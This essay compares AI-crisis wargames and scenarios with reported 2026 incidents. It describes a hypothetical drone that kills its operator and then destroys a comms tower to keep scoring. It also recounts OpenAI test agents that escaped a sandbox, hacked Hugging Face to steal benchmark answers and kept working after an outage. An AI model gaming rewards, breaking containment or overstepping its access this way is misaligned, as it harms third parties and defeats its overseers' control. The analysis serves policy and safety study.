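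The dice are a clever part of the design, because another roll might have given Adler a character that shared human values. They also forced him to pursue aims that were not his own, which is some protection against mirror-imaging. But the organizers chose the odds, and they believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want.

It is only partial protection. The officials in Robot Insurgency who asked for a psychological analysis of a rogue AI would have got one here, but it would have described how Steven Adler thinks when given an unusual goal. Adler points out that a real superintelligence would probably make better plans than his. He would also get tired, forget things and be limited to one place at a time, while software can easily run in several. A human player is most useful early in the story, while the AI is still roughly as capable as a person and has to decide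 whether to lie about its aims, wait or make a deal. After that, the other players are practicing against a much weaker opponent than the one they are worried about.

The AI Futures Project offers on its *About Us* page to run the exercise for anyone who asks, so a defense ministry could take part by setting aside an afternoon.

### When the AI comes first and the rival second

In Robot Insurgency, players suspect governments for a while before they learn about the AI. The Institute for Security and Technology reversed that order in an exercise at a symposium in Washington on 8 April 2025. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a scenario that opened with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. Signs of foreign interference came later, along with infrastructure weaknesses and hints that China might have reached AGI. The players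 took roles such as the CIA, the State Department and China.

Comparing the two exercises could show whether people stick with the first explanation they hear. Players who start with an escaped AI might dismiss signs of foreign interference, and players who start with China might be slow to blame software. But the Institute for Security and Technology does not report which explanation its players settled on. It also introduced them to its research on AI failures beforehand, so they were ready to take an accident seriously.

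Having someone play China improved on RAND's design, because that person could respond to an American offer of cooperation. The clearest result, however, was the same as RAND's. "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual", said Peter Huang, a participant, who doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover every possibility. The institute used the results in a research project on loss of control and human oversight, funded by the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

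### Red Horizon 2018

Seven years earlier, Red Horizon, a crisis exercise at Harvard, had produced a runaway AI that the organizers may not have planned. The exercise brings together up to 70 leaders from government, the armed forces and industry, in teams that represent the United States, China, Russia and NATO. Dozens of specialists operate the software that moves each side's forces.

The Davis Center's *Race Against the AI* describes what happened to the American team in 2018. Its commanders were watching their forces on a large screen, fairly relaxed because negotiations with China and Russia were under way, when the system crashed. They suspected the internet connection, then a cyberattack, then China. The crash had caused AI software to take over the American side and try to win, which in practice meant destroying everyone else. When the screen came back, it showed the paths of American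 missiles to targets in Russia and China, submarines on the surface, and a clock counting down from fifty. The team's specialist canceled the launches one by one with his mouse and finished with about five seconds left.

The account gives a software crash as the cause and mentions no script. If the crash was real, a computer program produced the danger while the people in the room were thinking about something else, so it was neither an inject nor an unprompted finding. It would also be a small but real example of misalignment, because somebody had given a program the goal of winning a wargame, presumably without meaning it to end the world to do so. Will Weinfield, one of the players, said that nobody had come "thinking Skynet was possible", a reference to the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Unlike Skynet, the software did not hide or try to stop the man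 with the mouse.

The account calls for some caution, because it ends by inviting readers to register for the next Red Horizon, and the countdown is good advertising. If the Davis Center has the details right, the players immediately asked how to shut the system down once they understood what they were seeing. They also asked whether the Russians and Chinese could see it, and how to signal that it was a mistake. A back channel would answer these questions. Yet once the danger had passed, the Americans didn't tell the other three teams, who heard about it only at the final debrief. In a real crisis, Moscow might have spotted the submarines and drawn its own conclusions. Candor was much easier for the RAND players who wanted to warn China about a rogue AI, because that AI had no known owner.

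### Colonel Hamilton's drone

The most famous military exercise involving a rogue AI never took place. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's summary of his talk, quoted by Gizmodo, described a simulated test in which an AI-enabled drone had to find and destroy missile sites, with a human giving final permission. Training had taught the drone that destroying the sites was the preferred outcome, so when the operator refused permission, it killed the operator. After its trainers taught it not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

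News organizations around the world picked up the story, and the Air Force denied that it had run any such test. Hamilton then said he "misspoke", according to Aviacionline's *USAF official denies that AI-controlled drone has turned against its human operator*. He had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reproduces the society's correction, in which he says, "We've never run that experiment", but adds that nobody needs to run it to see that the outcome is plausible.

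A simple scoring example supports his point. Suppose the drone earns 10 points for each missile site, there are ten sites, and the operator forbids three of the strikes. An obedient drone scores 70. A drone that kills the operator first can destroy all ten sites and score 100. If the trainers subtract 50 points for killing the operator, that option scores only 50, but destroying the tower still scores 100. The trainers can subtract points for destroying the tower too, but then they have to anticipate whatever the drone might try next.

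A better approach is to give the drone 10 points whenever it obeys a refusal. Obedience then also scores 100, so the drone gains nothing by silencing the operator. But obeying a refusal is easier than destroying a missile site, so the drone might learn to propose strikes on hospitals, be refused each time and never attack a missile site.

The story also requires the drone to discover that killing the operator would increase its reward. A drone that learns only by trial and error could discover this only if its training simulation included an operator it could shoot at, and a careful designer would probably leave that out. An AI that can reason about its own situation wouldn't need that training to work it out.

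The episode is no evidence of what an exercise can uncover, since no exercise took place. It does show that in 2023 the officer in charge of testing the Air Force's AI knew about misalignment and thought it was worth explaining to a military audience, though he had to borrow the example from outsiders.

### Zweibelson's war between machines

Ben Zweibelson's scenario in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press, also has no players. China gets its own AGI in 2027, partly by stealing from American companies, and in May 2030 an American AGI seizes control of US defenses. Within 12 hours, the Chinese AGI judges that an attack is almost certain and responds worldwide. The two systems destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology, which returns humanity to the seventeenth century overnight and leaves neither side sure who won.

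In this scenario, governments have agreed that no AGI may harm a human being, and neither system does so directly. But a seventeenth-century economy could not feed anything like today's population, so the two systems would presumably cause billions of deaths without breaking the rule. The case of Hamilton's drone involved a similar gap between what its trainers penalized and what they meant to prevent.

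The scenario also presents RAND's attribution problem from the rival's side. When one country loses control of its defenses to an AI, its rival sees them behave strangely and has to guess whether a government ordered it. Zweibelson's Chinese AGI assumes the worst, and no human has time to object. A back channel between diplomats would have helped little unless the AI systems also had one.

Zweibelson wants the "Free World" to win the race to AGI and to avert the dangers the winner would still face. He doesn't discuss whether these aims might conflict, although in his story the American AGI uses the race to argue for taking control.

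### Whose AI is it?

The table compares these cases by who created them, who took part and where the dangerous AI came from.

| Case | Host or author | Players | Origin of the AI threat | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Horizon, 2018 | Harvard | Up to 70 leaders in four teams | Software that takes over the American forces | A specialist cancels the launches, and the team keeps quiet |
| Rogue-drone story, 2023 | Colonel Hamilton | None | An Air Force drone | Trainers change the scoring, and the drone finds another way |
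| Crisis simulation, April 2025 | Institute for Security and Technology | Symposium guests, as American agencies and foreign powers | Possibly an AI laboratory | Teams struggle to verify the intelligence and have no plan to follow |
| Robot Insurgency, 2025 | RAND | 50 officials and analysts, as the Principals Committee | Unknown | Players consider China a suspect, then want its help |
| Exercise based on *AI 2027* | AI Futures Project | About a dozen, one of them as the AI | An advanced AI whose values depend on dice | Varies with the players' choices |
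| Scenario of February 2026 | Ben Zweibelson | None | An American AGI that seizes national defenses | None in time |

No defense ministry or intelligence agency ran any of these exercises, and none seems to have published one of its own in which AI is the threat. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, came closest to being a government host in spring 2025, when it helped run the full-day exercise behind *AI National Security Scenarios*. The dangers in that Canadian report include a rogue superintelligence.

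The exercises differ in where the AI comes from. Hamilton and Zweibelson both wrote for military audiences and imagined AI that turns on the armed forces using it. In the two exercises where players took the roles of American agencies and had to find a culprit, the AI came from a laboratory or had no specified origin. If nobody knows who built the agents, players can treat the problem as external and avoid an awkward conversation about why a department trusted them.

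The European sessions suggest that the discussion would change if the players' own government were responsible for the AI. In those sessions, acting against FlowGPT's developer meant admitting that the government had been wrong to back it. RAND could get the same effect in Robot Insurgency by changing one inject. In the second turn, the players would learn that investigators have traced the agents to a logistics system that the Pentagon rushed into service the previous spring, but that the evidence is incomplete and a Chinese intrusion remains possible. The player acting as secretary of defense would then have a strong personal reason to keep suspecting China, and the others would have to decide how much longer to listen to that player.

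## How the scenarios compare with the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, investigators traced a real attack by AI agents to an American owner, OpenAI, which learned that its agents were responsible by talking to the victim. Two months later, CNN reported that US forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. RAND's Robot Insurgency gave its players good practice in dealing with an attack without knowing who was responsible, but it did not prepare them for agents that were trying to do well on a test, or for a crisis that began with an error on their own side.

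### Who attacked Hugging Face?

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that it had detected an intrusion earlier that week. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The attack reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company had found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public. It later counted more than 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026).

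At first Hugging Face did not know which language model had powered the agents. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* adds that the company could not tell whether "the attackers" had used a hosted model or one that anyone can download. The word "attackers" assumes that somebody had sent the agents. Hugging Face does not seem to have said publicly whom it suspected first, so the case can't show whether a real victim would suspect China as readily as RAND's players did.

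*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. On 16 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether it had been affected too. Three days later OpenAI identified an attack on its own systems by its own agents, and started canceling the credentials involved. Some of these belonged to Hugging Face, so on 20 July OpenAI asked for help canceling them. Hugging Face replied that it had already canceled them because the intruder had used them. OpenAI realized only then that it was investigating the same incident as Hugging Face.

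Identifying the source therefore took about a week from when Hugging Face noticed the intruder, and eleven days from the first of the 17,600 actions. OpenAI published its findings on 21 July and said it had discovered the incident internally. It did discover the attack on its own systems internally, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked another company until Hugging Face announced the breach.

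In Robot Insurgency, too, the players learn after a week that AI agents acted alone, but they learn it from an intelligence briefing. In July, this came out only because two companies shared what they knew and one of them admitted that the agents were its own. An owner with more to lose might have kept quiet, as the American team did in Harvard's Red Horizon exercise when software briefly took over the team's missiles.

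OpenAI had several earlier warning signs. Its agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May, according to researchers cited in CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026). On 4 July, Willison notes, the agents' activity caused an outage inside OpenAI. Staff cleaned up the damage, but by 8 July the agents had found a new way to exchange messages. The national security practitioners surveyed that spring and summer had complained that nobody had a process for turning a warning sign into a decision. OpenAI's response dealt with the outage but not with the behavior that had caused it.

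Authority to respond was split between the companies. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own computers but couldn't shut them down at the source. OpenAI could, but for days it didn't know they had attacked anyone else. Willison's timeline has no entry for a government agency. In RAND's exercise, the president's most senior advisers are in charge from the start, although in the real incident they would have had to contact OpenAI before they could do much.

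*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) mentions two reactions from legislators. A House bill would require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems, much like the off switches that some of RAND's players proposed, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed halting AI development. A kill switch might have ended the July attack sooner, but only if someone at OpenAI had known the attack was happening.

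### An attack to do well on a test

OpenAI had been testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* reports that the company concluded the agents had tried to cheat. The agents targeted Hugging Face only because they inferred it would hold the solutions, and they broke in to get them. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym".

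Players in RAND's game asked for research into the psychology of rogue AI. The July agents were only trying to get a good test score, but knowing that is useful. Responders who know it can end the test, look for other places where the answers might be, and warn the owners of those places, steps that would not occur to a committee that thought it was fighting a foreign government.

People who write about misalignment had anticipated this kind of motive, and an exercise designer could have found it in CNAS's coin experiment or in the Institute for Security and Technology's list of warning signs. RAND chose not to specify a motive, which made its scenario more frightening but left the players without one to reason about.

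### A false report about a ship

The second incident happened in the spring, during the war with Iran, but came to light in September. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that an alarming intelligence report had circulated across the US military about a Chinese ship in the Middle East supposedly carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

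Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, explains how the mistake spread. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report. The second step may have done as much damage as the first, because a report in the usual format looks as though someone has already checked it carefully, so readers are less likely to question it than a chatbot's answer.

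Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the evidence more closely, found the error and stopped the operation. Their check was much like a devil's advocate's review, but they apparently did it because the operation was important, not because any rule required it. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in identifying and selecting targets.

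CNN relied on four unnamed sources, and only one said the episode "almost started a war". Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN, so there is no official version to compare. CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying. The Maritime Executive's more modest claim, that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident, seems fair.

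Rivalry with China added to the danger. The cargo claim would have caused alarm about a ship from any country, but boarding a Chinese ship by mistake would have been more likely to lead to conflict than boarding a Norwegian one, which would probably have ended with an apology. Rivalry is also one reason the analyst had a chatbot to ask. In the CNN extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials argue that America must not fall behind in adopting AI because it may one day have to fight China.

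The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* had also warned that AI could give leaders false confidence in the information behind their decisions, including information from systems with no direct connection to nuclear weapons. In March 2026, Defense One described a Princeton study in which a popular chatbot's ordinary replies made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

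The military's public warnings focused instead on deception by malign actors. In August, months after the ship incident, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, warned in Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) that malign actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' trust in digital information. That is a real problem, but an analyst in his own command had already misled military leaders with no malign actor involved.

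Biddle thinks the fuss over rogue AI has distracted people from this sort of danger. His best point is that the model that nearly caused a clash with China was under direct human supervision, so a defense ministry could solve the problem of runaway agents and still have the same accident. He overstates the case in suggesting that the incident could have led to human extinction, which would have required a boarding, a military response from China and then a nuclear war. The July intrusion also did happen, so the danger of AI acting without orders is more than an invention of the technology industry.

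### Comparing scenario and event

The table compares Robot Insurgency with the two incidents. The exercise matches the ship incident poorly, but it was never meant to cover an intelligence error, so this is not a design fault. The mismatch does show what a program of exercises can miss.

| | Robot Insurgency | Hugging Face intrusion | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Unknown attacker, then rogue AI agents | Unknown owner, then OpenAI | Officials blame a ship that had done nothing known to be wrong |
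| Motive | None known | To do well on a test | None; the chatbot made an error |
| Scale | Worldwide | OpenAI and Hugging Face, with more than 17,600 actions against the latter | One report and one ship |
| Physical harm | Twenty-six people dead in Los Angeles | None reported | None, because officials stopped the operation |
| Company's role | No known developer | OpenAI owns the agents and helps to identify them | A chatbot supplies the false finding |
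| Rival state's role | China is a suspect, then a desirable partner | The victim investigates with a Chinese model | China owns the ship that US forces prepare to board |

RAND did best on attribution, because in July Hugging Face needed the agent-tracing tools that RAND's players had asked for. But no company in the scenario knew, or could find out, that the agents were its own. The July case strengthens the argument for adding such a company as a player, with a private brief that includes puzzling damage to its own systems.

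No exercise seems to have anticipated the part a Chinese model played in the July case. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading AI models, but their safety restrictions blocked the work (Axios, *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, 2026). It then turned to GLM, a Chinese model. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, wrote that restricting American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle easily was "only making ourselves less competitive" (quoted in Fortune, 20 July 2026).

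Sacks's complaint about the restrictions was reasonable, since they did get in a defender's way, but he made it before OpenAI announced that the agents were American. He fit the incident into the race with China without knowing who was responsible. The players in Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise, by contrast, had been given a script that included a Chinese threat. After OpenAI's announcement, a security specialist told SC Media UK that the intrusion might still push American policymakers toward wider restrictions because they worry about downloadable Chinese models.

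The ship incident has no close match in these exercises. The nearest is a discussion in Two Moonshots, where players considered how to verify intelligence that China would reach AGI within 12 months. They were right to question it, but it concerned a secret program in another country, while the false claim in the spring came from software that an American was using at work.

### Misalignment or poor engineering?

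Experts disagree about what went wrong in July. Eric Brandwine, an engineer and vice president at Amazon, told SC Media UK that the incident had less to do with rogue models than with the infrastructure around them. A goal-seeking system will take any path to its goal, including paths its makers never intended, so engineers must build the limits outside the system, where its reasoning cannot override them. Amazon sells infrastructure, but that doesn't make him wrong. OpenAI had removed some of the models' usual restrictions on hacking for the test, which made the external limits even more important.

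Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics, argues in Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026) that computer scientists have known for decades that software with a fixed objective may pursue it in any way that nobody has ruled out, so a company that fails to specify the limits should not be surprised by the result. In his view, headlines about agents "going rogue" wrongly suggest that the companies could do little about it.

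The best counterargument is that a stronger barrier would have contained the agents without changing what they were trying to do, so the next barrier would have to hold against more capable agents. This matters especially to the armed forces, because commanders want to give AI wide access to data and command systems, and an agent with legitimate access doesn't need to break through anything. OpenAI's remedies cover both explanations, since it promised to tighten controls on its infrastructure, even if this slows its research, and to strengthen its models' alignment.

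The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Desai's software pursues its objective in ways its makers did not intend, so it is misaligned in the ordinary sense of the word, which does not require malice. The intrusion therefore involved both misalignment and poor containment. The two sides still disagree about whether developers can state the limits completely enough. Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone found another way to silence its operator each time its trainers closed one off, which suggests that stating the limits completely is hard.

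OpenAI could check this by repeating the test in a properly sealed environment, once with the original instructions and once with an explicit ban on touching anything outside it. If the ban stopped the agents from looking for a way out, Desai's remedy would look much stronger. If they kept looking, better instructions would not be enough. Researchers would also have to vary the test, since the agents might behave well only because they recognized it.

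The incident counts as loss of control under the Senate bill that covers any system pursuing unintended goals, but not under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because OpenAI regained control without extreme cost once it understood what was happening.

The ship incident was a different kind of failure, because nothing suggests that the chatbot was pursuing a goal of its own. It was unreliable rather than misaligned. A better model might well have prevented the mistake, and The Maritime Executive notes that recent models invent fewer results. There is no similar reason to expect that a better model would have prevented what the July agents did, since they already ran on two of OpenAI's strongest models.

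### Why two incidents cannot validate a method

RAND deserves little credit for predicting uncertain attribution, because attackers usually hide and almost any scenario about a cyberattack would include it. Suppose 95 percent of scenarios written with a good method would include it, and 80 percent of those written with a worthless one. Someone who began by giving RAND's method even odds of being good would then be only about 54 percent confident that it was (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54). A scenario in which the agents attacked a website to do better on a test would have deserved far more credit, because hardly anyone would have written it by chance.

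The two incidents are also famous because they were alarming. Desai cites an Axios report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving their agents. With that many to choose from, a determined supporter could find a match for nearly any scenario, while a critic could point to thousands of incidents that match none. It would be fairer to record each scenario's predictions in advance and score them against every incident disclosed in the following year, including the unremarkable ones.

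A scenario that never comes true can still be useful, because preparing for one emergency can help in a different one. The robot attack on Los Angeles in the scenario never happened, but if governments had acted on the players' request for a way to trace agents, Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI several days sooner. A scenario may also look like a bad prediction because officials acted on it and prevented the disaster it described.

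But a drill can also teach the wrong habit. Officials who practice responding to Chinese attacks, with briefings that are always accurate, may get better at acting quickly on a report like the one about the ship. A designer could easily correct this by including one briefing paper that is false because an analyst's chatbot got something wrong, and not telling the players. The designer could then measure how long they took to ask where the information came from.

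The Pentagon already has a way to involve AI companies in such work. Its contracts with leading AI companies provide for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", according to an account in The Intercept excerpted by the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry. In these exercises, the companies predict dangers from their own future products.

Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, questions whether these companies are fit to help build guardrails, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing. She also objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and wants independent assessments instead. The companies have knowledge that outsiders lack, including records of how they trained their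 models. But on 16 July OpenAI was still asking Hugging Face whether it might be one of the victims. If the Pentagon holds these exercises, it should also invite the people who answered OpenAI's question.
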